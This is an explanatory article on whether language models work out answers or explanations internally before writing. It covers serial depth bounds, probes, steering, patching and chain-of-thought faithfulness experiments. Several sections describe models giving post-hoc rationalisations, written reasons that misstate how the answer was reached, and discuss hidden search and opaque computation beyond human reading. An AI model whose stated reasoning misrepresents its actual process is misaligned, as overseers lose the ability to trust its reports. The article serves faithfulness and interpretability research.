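# Do language models work out an explanation internally before they answer, and how could one test for hidden search?

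## What can a language model compute before it writes the first word of its answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. When it answers a question, it can also give reasons, which people tend to read as an account of how it reached the answer. The model may sometimes have worked out those reasons internally before it wrote anything, perhaps by comparing several candidate answers and keeping the best. But it may also have reached the answer by a shortcut and put the reasons together afterwards. Telling these cases apart is a task for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

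When a user asks whether the sentence "Lionel Messi scored a three-pointer" is plausible, a model might reply, "No, because Messi plays football and a three-pointer is a basketball shot." (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), reports tests of five small open models on questions of this kind.) The model could produce this same reply in two ways. It may retrieve both facts before it answers, compare them, and say "No" because they don't match. Or it may say "No" only because "Messi" and "three-pointer" rarely occur together in its training text, and retrieve the two facts afterwards to complete the sentence.

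### One forward pass

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and passes the vector through a stack of layers that update it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this changing vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result, so the vector at any layer is the sum of the original token vector and the results of all earlier layers. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

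Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information between positions, and in models that generate text it can copy only from earlier positions to later ones. The other part, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it produces probabilities for the next token. A sampling step outside the network draws one token from those probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the next pass starts again at the first layer. For example, if a pass gives "No" 80% and "Yes" 20%, plain sampling will start about one reply in five with "Yes", and the next pass will continue from the less likely answer.

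### Where unwritten work can happen

Before the model produces "No", it runs every layer at every position of the prompt. A low layer might add something like "footballer" at the position of "Messi" and, in the same step, something like "basketball" at the position of "three-pointer". A higher layer at the final position can then fetch both by attention and compare them. The LessWrong forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* gives a similar example. If the prompt lists some capital cities and asks which country the second one is in, the model has probably looked up all the countries while processing the names.

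Within a pass, the model cannot send a result back to earlier layers. If the comparison happens at layer 20 of 26, layers 21 to 26 can use the outcome, at this position and at later ones. Layer 5 cannot, so the model cannot go back and look up another fact based on the result. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the layers stacked vertically and the tokens running from left to right. In a standard model, information then moves only "up" or "right" unless it is written out as a token.

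Before it writes the first word of its answer, a model with $L$ layers can compute a chain of at most $L$ results, each depending on the previous one. This limit holds for any prompt length, because each result must be computed at least one layer above the one it depends on. The total amount of work does grow with the prompt, since a prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n \times L$ layer applications. GPT-3, which has 96 layers, performs 1,920 layer applications for a 20-token question and 192,000 for a 2,000-token question, but the longest possible chain is 96 in both cases.

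This bound limits serial steps, which can be fewer than the steps a person would write down. Adding 64 numbers one after another takes 63 serial additions. Adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on, takes only six rounds, because the additions within each round can happen at the same time. Similarly, a network could in principle score 64 possible answers in parallel and find the highest score in six rounds of pairwise comparison. So the bound does not rule out a hidden search that considers many answers in a few serial steps.

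Limited depth matters when each step needs the outcome of the previous one and regrouping the steps doesn't help. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call such problems "inherently serial" and find them in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that complexity theorists widely believe shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, the standard model of choosing actions step by step when outcomes are partly random. This suggests that a network of limited depth would struggle with a lot of planning in a single pass, and that it is much less likely to look many moves ahead than to weigh many options at once.

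### Measuring the bound

Counting layers is a crude way to measure computation because architectures differ in what a layer computes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead count elementary operations with at most two inputs: additions, multiplications and simple functions of one number. Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output.

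- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function that sets negative numbers to zero. That makes 2 steps, since all four units work at the same time.
- The second hidden layer multiplies (1 step), sums four terms in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function again (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies and sums, which makes 3.

The depth is at most 9, although the network performs many more than nine operations.

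To define a language model's opaque serial depth, researchers mark some points of its computation as readable by people, above all the written tokens. The depth is the length of the longest run of operations between one readable point and the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. (Without the size limit, a giant lookup table would make any function look shallow.) Nobody can find the shallowest circuit in practice, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths, the bounds run from 4,490 for the 1B model, which has 26 layers, to 11,662 for the 27B model, which has 62. That is roughly 170 to 190 operations per layer.

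Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, tightened the accounting by allowing any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single operation, and arrived at 1,954 for the same 1B model. Absolute figures thus depend heavily on the convention, and only comparisons under one convention mean much. They also give a rule of thumb for standard models, which comes to this:

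$$\text{depth} \approx (17 + 4w + t) \times L$$

$L$ is again the number of layers, $w$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries in the residual-stream vector, and $t$ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens in the text, both rounded up. The logarithms appear because sums are computed by adding numbers in pairs. For the 1B model, which has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, the depth is 1,716 for a text of 32 tokens and 1,976 for a text of 32,768 tokens. Making the text about a thousand times longer therefore increases the depth by 15%, while the parallel work grows about a thousandfold.

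The bound can depend more on which points are counted as readable than on anything in the formula. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that revises many tokens together over repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's bound at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model if people cannot read what passes between the steps, and at 1.1 times if they can.

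These figures are upper limits on unwritten reasoning, and a model may do far less. Among open models that reason in writing, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000 operations. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the deepest, about 12,200 of the operations come from a normalisation routine that handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned parameters. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* examined the residual streams of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models and found that layers in the second half contribute much less than those in the first. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) tested what models can do in practice without written reasoning. In one benchmark, a model had to signal its solution by the language of its first token, and GPT-4.5 was right about 75% of the time.

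Newer designs can raise this limit. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose 22 layers run twice and so act like 44. A fixed number of loops multiplies the limit but does not remove it. Press reports in September 2026 said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping, without official confirmation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

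Some designs remove the limit on how many sequential steps a model can compute without writing text. Models keep a cache of what attention needs from earlier positions. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes looped models in which different loops share slots in that cache. An early loop at one token can then read what a late loop stored at the previous token. Because this information doesn't have to pass through the text, the depth of unwritten computation can grow with every token. Feeding the final vector back in as the next input, in place of a token, has the same effect. A thousand such steps give a thousand times the depth of one pass.

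### Why written tokens lift the bound

In a standard model, later layers can pass results back to earlier layers only through the text the model writes. Each new token enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it. If GPT-3 starts its reply with "No", the longest chain of layers behind that word is 96. If it writes 50 tokens of reasoning first, "No" comes out of the 51st pass, and the chain can be 51 × 96 = 4,896 layers long. This added depth is the computational case for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. The opaque depth does not grow, because each stretch between readable tokens is still one pass deep. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign a whole written-out solution the same opaque depth as a single pass at full text length.

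Writing intermediate steps makes it easier for a model to tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. If the model writes "odd" or "even" after each digit to track the count so far, each step requires only the last word written and the next digit. A model that must answer at once has to combine all the digits within its fixed number of layers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that if depth and numerical precision stay fixed while the input grows, a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which excludes the odd-or-even problem. With $T$ written steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can.

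These theorems describe what a model could do with some setting of its weights, for inputs of any length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) ties the added power closely to the number of written steps, but notes that its positive results do not show that training will find such a setting. A model also may not use the extra computation that these steps allow. It can write 50 tokens of reasoning even though its first pass had already fixed the answer.

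The bound still gives a partial test for the Messi reply. The model computed "No" in one pass and the words after "because" over several. A reason that takes more serial steps than one pass allows cannot have produced the "No", unless the model recalled the reason instead of working it out. The reason in this reply takes only two lookups and a comparison, which fit easily in one pass, so the test does not rule it out. Later passes can also read what the first pass left in the residual stream at the prompt positions, so the explanation may reuse that work or start from nothing. Finding out which happened requires looking at the activations, the numbers that the network computes along the way.

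### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict something, such as the final answer, from a model's activations. Cox and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token before the written reasoning, over 500 training questions per task. They averaged the vectors from questions that ended in a "yes" answer, subtracted the average for "no", and scored new questions by how closely their vectors aligned with the difference. If the scores separate the Messi question from plausible ones, the verdict is readable at that point, but this does not show that the model has made a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before the model mentions an option may be detecting the coming mention, and recommends training a second probe to predict the next mention as a check.

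Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. If the model uses the probe's "yes" direction to choose its answer, adding that direction should turn "No, because…" into "Yes, because…". Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model's output, so Cox and colleagues compared the effect with that of random vectors of the same length, at right angles to the probe direction.

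Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. A researcher could run the model on "Stephen Curry scored a three-pointer", store the vector at the player's name in some middle layer, and insert it at the same place in the Messi run. If the reply changes to "Yes", the answer depended on something in that vector. If it stays "No", the information may still have reached the answer through other activations.

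A feature is a direction or unit in the network that is active for one recognisable concept. Researchers usually find features by training a dictionary, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items chosen from many thousands. In the Messi question, a "basketball" feature that is active before the "No" would suggest that part of the reason came before the answer.

A transcoder uses sparse features to approximate the output of one of the model's feed-forward layers from the same input. By replacing the original feed-forward layers with transcoders, a researcher can trace how features influence one another. The path might run from "Messi" to "football" to "No", or directly from the two names to "No" without a feature for the sport. Because the approximation is never exact, a path found this way is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researcher can test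 by steering or patching that model.

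## What would count as a precomputed explanation or a hidden search?

Probes, steering and patching can only test a precise claim, but "the model worked it out beforehand" can mean at least five different things. Suppose a user needs a room for one night and asks a model which of three hotels is cheapest overall. Hotel A costs £80 plus a £30 taxi (£110 in total), hotel B costs £95 plus a £5 taxi (£100), and hotel C costs £70 plus a £45 taxi (£115), so B is the cheapest. A model that replies "B" may have reached that answer in very different ways.

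### Five readings

A model uses a lookup or heuristic when it answers from a stored association or a surface cue, without computing what the question asks for. The smallest number in this prompt is the £5 for the taxi, so a model that picks the option with the smallest number will correctly choose B. A cue can also influence the answer without determining it. For example, it might give B a 60% chance at the start, and the sums the model then writes out could still decide the answer.

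Answer pre-commitment means that the model has fixed its final answer internally before it begins its written reasoning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give an exact way to date a commitment. For a yes-or-no question, they take the probabilities that the model itself assigns to the two answers at each point in the text, and compute

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

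The model counts as committed from the earliest point at which $\delta$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88% to 12%), provided the other answer never overtakes it before the model states its verdict. The eventual answer is the one the model gives, right or wrong.

Pre-commitment requires the model to commit to its answer before the first word of reasoning, not just before the verdict. When Zhang and colleagues asked a small Qwen model whether the sum of four numbers was even, the verdict appeared at token 43 on average and the commitment came about 17 tokens earlier, near token 26, well after the model had started writing. A commitment can also be reversible. Cox and colleagues found that their models hardly needed written reasoning to spot anachronisms, yet changed more than half of their correct answers when their reasoning was replaced with misleading reasoning.

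A model can choose B using the smallest-number cue, without computing a total. If it does compute one, it has taken a latent step, which produces an intermediate result in the model's activations without writing it down. Latent steps affect the answer only if later computation uses them, and the explanation may not mention them. For example, the model could compute all three totals, choose B, and then write "because it is close to the station", a reason that often accompanies hotel recommendations in its training text.

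A model has a precomputed explanation if it internally represents the reasons for its answer before writing either the answer or the explanation, and that representation shapes what it writes. If a researcher changes the represented reason from "cheap taxi" to "cheap room", the written explanation should change with it.

This causal condition is needed because information about later words can be present as a by-product. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes "pre-caching", in which a model computes something because it will help later, from "breadcrumbs", in which the features that help with the next word happen to help with later words too. The evidence in GPT-2 pointed mostly to breadcrumbs, although pre-caching became more important in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that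 in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later words than features that serve the next word directly. A breadcrumb can still be part of a precomputed explanation if it causes the reasons that follow, but a probe that predicts those reasons from the breadcrumb doesn't show that it causes them.

The Messi reply could come from a precomputed explanation without any search. The mismatch between the two sports would lead to both the "No" and the words after "because", and the model would not need to compare possible answers.

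Hidden search is internal computation that represents several candidates, evaluates them and selects one based on the results. For the hotels, this means computing a total for each of A, B and C, comparing the totals and choosing the lowest. A model could do all this and still give the station as its reason, so hidden search does not imply a precomputed explanation either. The five readings therefore do not form a scale on which each implies the one before, and several can be true of the same reply.

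### Answer first and explanation first

A model can state its answer and then explain it, or write its reasoning and then answer. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) calls the first "Post-Hoc" and the second "Chain-of-Thought", and conjectures that reasoning written before the answer is more likely to reveal how the model decided.

If the answer comes before the written explanation, the explanation cannot have caused the answer, but it may still correctly describe how the model reached it. For example, a model might compute the totals, answer "B" and then report the totals. If the model instead chose B because that option had the smallest number, and worked out the totals afterwards, it might write the same sentence. The arithmetic would be correct, but the sentence would be a false account of how the model chose B. This is called post-hoc rationalisation, where the written reasons fit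 the answer but the model reached it in another way.

If a model writes its explanation before its answer, the explanation can influence the answer. It is a rationalisation only if the model had already settled on an answer, or at least leaned strongly towards one, before writing the reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this "implicit post-hoc rationalization". Its evidence suggests that frontier models often have a bias tied to a question's template and then build reasoning to justify the biased answer. Differences in which facts a model recalls could produce a similar pattern, but the paper finds this less likely.

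Researchers do not all use "post-hoc reasoning" in this sense. Cox and colleagues apply it whenever the model determines its answer before the chain of thought, however it does so. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also requires that the steps rationalise the answer instead of reflecting the process that produced it. A model that internally adds up the hotel prices, chooses B and then writes out the same sums is reasoning post hoc by the Cox definition, but not by the *FaithCoT-Bench* one. Evidence that a model chose its answer early therefore does not show that its stated reasons are inaccurate. *FaithCoT-Bench* has a separate category, "spurious reasoning chains", for steps that look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

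### What makes a computation a search

The standard definition of an optimizer comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It counts a system as an optimizer if the system internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle effectively, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the search for a good design.

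A model's behaviour can look a lot like search without showing whether the model searched internally. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave language models puzzles in which five entities each take one of five values, with several valid solutions. The models kept returning the same solution. Hou and Tang compared two search procedures that might predict that solution. One fills in the entities in name order, and the other starts with the entity that has the fewest values left. On new puzzles where the two procedures led to different solutions, 42% to 48% of outputs from the three main models matched the fewest-values procedure, and 11% to 16% matched name order.

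Hou and Tang present their rule as a description of outputs and make no claim about the internal computation. In their puzzles, each clue rules out one value for one entity, so the entity with the fewest values left is also the one the prompt mentions most often. A model that picks the most-mentioned entity would therefore start with the same one without counting the values left.

Looking for hidden search inside a network requires a precise definition of search. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes search at the highest level as a process that shrinks a large space of candidates to a single solution, which is too broad for this purpose. An image classifier also narrows many possibilities to one label, layer by layer, and few people would call that a search. Every language model ends its forward pass by scoring all the tokens in its vocabulary, so if scoring options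 and favouring the highest were enough, every forward pass would be a search.

A hidden search differs from ordinary classification in how the model computes the scores. In an ordinary classifier, the score for "cat" is the strength of the evidence for a cat in the image, and no part of the network needs to evaluate "cat" further as a candidate. In a hidden search, the model represents at least two candidates separately, computes a value for each from its own properties, and makes a choice that depends on how the values compare. For hotel A, the value is the total of £110, which the model can get only by adding A's two prices.

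Some results are hard to classify as either narrowing or search. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model that reasons through repeated steps in its hidden vectors instead of in text. They measured its probabilities for multiple-choice answers at every step. The probability first spread over several options, then concentrated on a front-runner, and in 32% of cases later moved away from it. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, the exploration phase was 54% shorter. Cui and Ye call this search, but a network that gradually accumulates evidence for each option could produce a similar trajectory. The probabilities alone therefore do not establish that the model evaluates candidates separately.

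It also matters whether the prompt supplies the candidates. The hotel prompt supplies all three, but when a user asks for the cheapest way to get from London to Paris, a model that searches has to come up with the train, the coach and the plane itself. Supplied candidates are much easier for a transformer to compare. It applies the same layers at every position in the prompt, so one learned routine for adding prices can run separately at each hotel. This works best if the question comes before the list, because otherwise the model processes the prices before it has the question. If the model has to evaluate several internally generated candidates at a single position, it could need a separate copy of the routine for each.

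Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) separate retrieval from selection in *From Parameters to Answers*. In one task, they ask which continent Kenya is in, so the model must retrieve "Africa" from its parameters. In another, the prompt gives Kenya the marker "dax" and China the marker "fep", and the model only has to select the requested record. When they reversed a component of the activations that distinguished one country from another in the continent task, both the answer and the later continent information changed. This is good evidence of directed retrieval, but retrieving one continent does not involve comparing it with others.

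A model's ability to produce an alternative also doesn't show that the model considered it. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, the main models gave even rarely chosen solutions 95% to 100% of the time, on average, when extra clues ruled out all the others. But the clues may have made those solutions available in a way the original prompt did not.

### Searches without a list of candidates

People often search without listing complete solutions. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a chess player who looks for threats, because any successful plan has to deal with them. Similarly, a model could rule out every hotel with a taxi above £20 and be left with B, without calculating a total for A or C. A researcher who looked for three totals would find nothing, even though the model had used the problem's constraints to reach its answer. Even if the model does represent candidates, it may store them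 in a compressed form that a probe cannot recognise.

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* draws another distinction. A selection process can try out many options and get feedback on each before it outputs one. A control process acts along a single path and corrects itself on the way, as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile does. The categories can be nested. A chess program acts as a controller over a whole game, where every move affects the outcome, but it chooses each move by selection. Demski treats the categories as loose clusters without a formal boundary.

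A broad definition of search could cover random guessing with pruning, gradual improvement of one solution, repeated halving of a range, and reasoning about constraints. But it would have to include almost any process that updates a set of options until one action remains, which gives a researcher little idea of what to look for in a network. The narrower definition, which requires several candidates, separate values, and a comparison, is testable, but a negative result doesn't rule out other kinds of search. A practical compromise is to test separately whether the network generates options, evaluates them, and eliminates any.

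### Why a model might or might not learn to search

The main argument for expecting search is that one compact, general method can replace many memorised responses. Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, whereas chess has far too many positions for such rules but can be played with one general strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, and for a long enough maze, a procedure that finds a path is shorter to describe than the list of turns.

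They illustrate the effect of variety with a toy model. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ situations, each of which needs its own response. It costs $f(x)$ bits to build a model that can do $x$ bits of search whenever it runs, and training spreads the remainder over all the situations. Each situation then receives

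$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

For illustration, suppose $P = 1{,}000$ and each bit of built-in search takes 50 bits of training. With 10 situations, direct tuning provides 100 bits for each, while putting all the training into search provides only 20 for each. With 200 situations, direct tuning provides 5 bits for each and search still provides 20. Search provides more than direct tuning once there are more than 50 situations.

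In the toy model, what works in one situation is useless in the next. This is clearly false of language, where a heuristic that helps with one question about hotels will usually help with many others. The enormous variety of prompts that language models receive is therefore weaker evidence for search than it may seem.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post by Ivan Vendrov, disputes the argument that training favours search because search is compact. Human programmers like short programs because their time is limited, and explicit search is often the shortest program that solves a problem. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, works under different constraints. The architecture fixes the amount of computation and memory in advance, and training adjusts the parameters to make the best use of both. Any computation used to evaluate poor candidates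 is unavailable for better heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this, since they expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics prepared during training.

Transformers also have difficulty learning to search. NicholasKees and janus note that a standard model cannot run the same layer twice in one pass, so it would have to learn an evaluation routine again in every layer that needs one. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that part of a search algorithm may bring no benefit without the rest.

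Defenders of the search hypothesis reply that this argument assumes brute-force search. According to the post's summary, John Wentworth responds to Vendrov that some heuristics are useful for a very wide range of goals, and that search is recursive, meaning that a routine that can accept new goals can also solve the subproblems of a larger problem. A commenter on the post expects networks to learn many heuristics and then use them to search efficiently. Vendrov agrees that search is a matter of degree and says it may well develop in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

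Much of this disagreement is about how many candidates a process must evaluate to count as search. The argument that search takes too much computation is strong against the idea that a model enumerates thousands of plans in one pass, but weak against the idea that it adds up three hotel bills in parallel. The objection about repeated layers is also weaker for looped transformers. However, a model that can write out its reasoning can easily search there, so it has less need to search silently. On balance, these arguments make small hidden searches over supplied candidates fairly plausible, and large searches over internally generated candidates much less so. Experiments are needed to establish whether any trained network searches at all.

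### What each reading predicts

Removing the written reasoning does little to distinguish the five readings, because a model can keep its answer under all of them. Researchers have often treated an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unchanged answers occurred mostly on questions where the model had a strong initial belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where the belief was weak.

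Researchers can learn more by altering the activations, if the edit is specific enough. NicholasKees and janus doubt that one can always change a single belief, such as whether a chess king is safe, without disturbing many related ones. An edit that just boosts the word "A" would make the model answer A however it normally chooses its answer. To test for search, a researcher has to alter the model's representation of something like hotel A's total, and can then check the effect by varying the question. Lowering A's total from £110 to £90 should make A the answer to "Which is cheapest?", and raising it to £130 should make A the answer to "Which is dearest?" Raising an activation that merely favours A would push the model towards A whichever question the user asked.

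Each prediction below considers one reading on its own and assumes the edit works as intended. "Open" means the reading makes no prediction without further assumptions.

| Reading | Remove the written reasoning | Decode the answer early | Alter an internal reason, such as "B has a cheap taxi" | Alter one candidate's internal value, such as A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup or heuristic | Answer stays if the cue alone settles it | Possible as soon as the model has processed the cue | Answer stays, unless the edit also changes the cue | No effect, because the answer does not depend on such a value |
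| Answer pre-commitment | Answer stays | Possible before the first word of reasoning | Open: depends on how the model reached the answer | Open: depends on how the model reached the answer |
| Latent steps | Answer stays if the model can finish the steps without writing | Possible only after the steps that decide it; intermediate results appear earlier | Answer changes if the reason is one of the steps behind it | Answer changes only if the value is one of the steps behind it |
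| Precomputed explanation | Open for the answer; the reason is still present internally | Open for the answer; the reason is decodable before the model writes it | Written explanation changes to match; the answer changes too if it depends on that reason | Explanation changes only if it draws on that value |
| Hidden search | Answer stays if the search ends before writing begins | Several candidates and their values are decodable before the winner | Answer changes if the edit alters the ranking of the candidates | Answer switches to A when its total falls below B's, and stays at B otherwise |

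## What can tests on the written output show?

Researchers often have no access to a model's activations, because most companies with leading models offer only the text. They can still change the prompt or the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Two papers from 2023 started much of this work. Miles Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to bias models' answers, and found that the models' explanations did not reveal the source of the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning and kept the question the same.

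### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham's team at Anthropic tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the model wrote 100 samples of reasoning, each usually three to six sentences long. The researchers cut each sample after zero sentences, then one, then two and so on, and asked for the answer each time. If the answer at an early cut matched the final one, the remaining sentences had not changed it.

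The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. In the first two columns of scores below, 0 means the edit never changes the answer, and higher scores mean it does so more often.

| Benchmark | Score for cutting short | Score for inserting a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
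|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

An unchanged answer shows that the model did not need the missing text, but the model may still use that text when it is there. For example, a model might be able to add up three hotel bills in a single pass and also to read the totals from its written work, so removing the written work would not change the answer. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because a model that has to answer halfway through may make a new guess. This is one reason researchers also use probes.

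### Inserting a mistake

To test whether the model uses its written reasoning, Lanham and colleagues replaced one sentence of it with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

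Mistakes in the reasoning changed answers more than cuts did on all eight benchmarks. So the reasoning probably influenced some answers that the model could have reached without it, which fits what Cox and colleagues found with misleading reasoning. However, the two scores are not strictly comparable, because the model wrote new text after each mistake, and resampling can change the answer even without a mistake.

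An unchanged answer is again hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it a sentence later.

### Replacing the reasoning with filler

Written reasoning also gives a model extra forward passes, which the model could use for computation unrelated to the words. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for the question. If the model had been using the extra passes this way, the dots should have raised its accuracy, but accuracy did not rise on any benchmark and fell slightly on some.

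This is decent evidence that the 2023 model did no useful silent work while it processed the dots. It is weak evidence about other models, since a network may have to learn how to use filler. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that meaningless tokens could replace reasoning steps on some synthetic tasks. The test also cannot detect a search that the model finishes while reading the question, before the first dot.

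### Answer first or explanation first

Another test is to ask a model the same question twice, once with a prompt to answer first and once with a prompt to explain first. If the model chooses, say, hotel B both times, one forward pass was enough to reach that choice. If it chooses B only after writing an explanation, the writing probably helped.

The accuracy columns above come close to this comparison, but averages can hide changes to individual answers. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet cutting the reasoning changed more answers than on any other benchmark except AQuA. Reasoning must have corrected some answers and introduced errors in others, so researchers need to compare the two prompts question by question.

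Even a perfect match would not answer the main question. The model might select B at the start in both cases, or it might compute B in one pass under the first prompt and derive it again in writing under the second.

### Copying the last line

Worked solutions in maths benchmarks usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this line can distort any test that corrupts reasoning. Garcia gave small open models a grade-school maths problem with a complete solution and asked for the answer.

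For Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of the solution cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did no damage. This drop depended mostly on the answer line, so it doesn't show that the important calculation happens near the end. When Garcia removed that line but kept the rest of the solution, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points instead of 76.

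Garcia then varied the steps and the answer line separately. The same model's accuracy on 300 problems per condition was:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line mattered far more than the steps. The model could follow the steps, since in a related test with no answer line it solved 58% of problems, against 6% from the question alone. When Garcia added an emphatic wrong answer line to the same solutions, the model gave that wrong answer 87% of the time. It also copied wrong answers from the end of its own solutions about as often as from supplied ones.

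The position of the wrong answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer appeared at the end of the solution, and 2% of the time when it appeared in a header above the question. The effect also shrinks with model size. In the same format, the 32-billion-parameter version copied the wrong answer 1% of the time. The confound may therefore be small in today's leading models, though Garcia tested nothing larger than the 32-billion-parameter version.

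The confound affects some of the older results more than others. In the sample Lanham and colleagues print, the reasoning ends by naming the correct choice. Cutting the last sentence removes that statement, so some answers may have changed because the stated choice was missing rather than because the reasoning was incomplete. The confound affects their mistake test less, because the model rewrites everything after the mistake, including the last line.

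A model can copy an answer from a finished solution without having worked it out before writing. To test how early models can give the answer, Garcia let two Qwen models write their own solutions and stopped them after each step to ask for it. The 3B model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% when it finished. It gave the correct answer after the first step on only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, compared with 4.1% for the 7B model.

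These models therefore seem to have needed their written steps for most of the problems they solved. But the measure counts only correct answers, so it would miss a wrong answer that the model had chosen at the start. The result also depends on the task. Small models can rarely do several steps of arithmetic in one pass, but the model that Lanham and colleagues tested got 96% of ARC Easy right without written reasoning.

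### Scrambling the steps

If written steps affect the answer, one might assume that the model follows them as an argument. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested this by scrambling finished reasoning before a model read it. They used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, logic and medicine, with models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. One set of 1,500 questions gave these accuracies:

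| What the model reads besides the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.9% |
| All the words in random order | 69.6% |
| Three-word pieces in random order | 78.3% |
| Whole sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| The original reasoning | 84.2% |

The order of the sentences hardly mattered, and short phrases gave most of the benefit. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost none, so the benefit is specific to the reasoning text. Wang and Wei attribute this to "local co-occurrence activation", in which the words of the reasoning and their immediate neighbors trigger the relevant answer.

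They also found very little copying. Removing every sentence that stated the answer made almost no difference. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, the model chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time.

Wang and Wei removed true answer lines, while Garcia's strongest results come from adding false ones, which explains part of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Garcia's 3B model also stayed at 96% accuracy when its answer line was missing and the steps were intact. The remaining difference may come from Wang and Wei's newer models or from the tasks, since an arithmetic solution builds up to a number that isn't in the question, while a multiple-choice question already contains the right answer.

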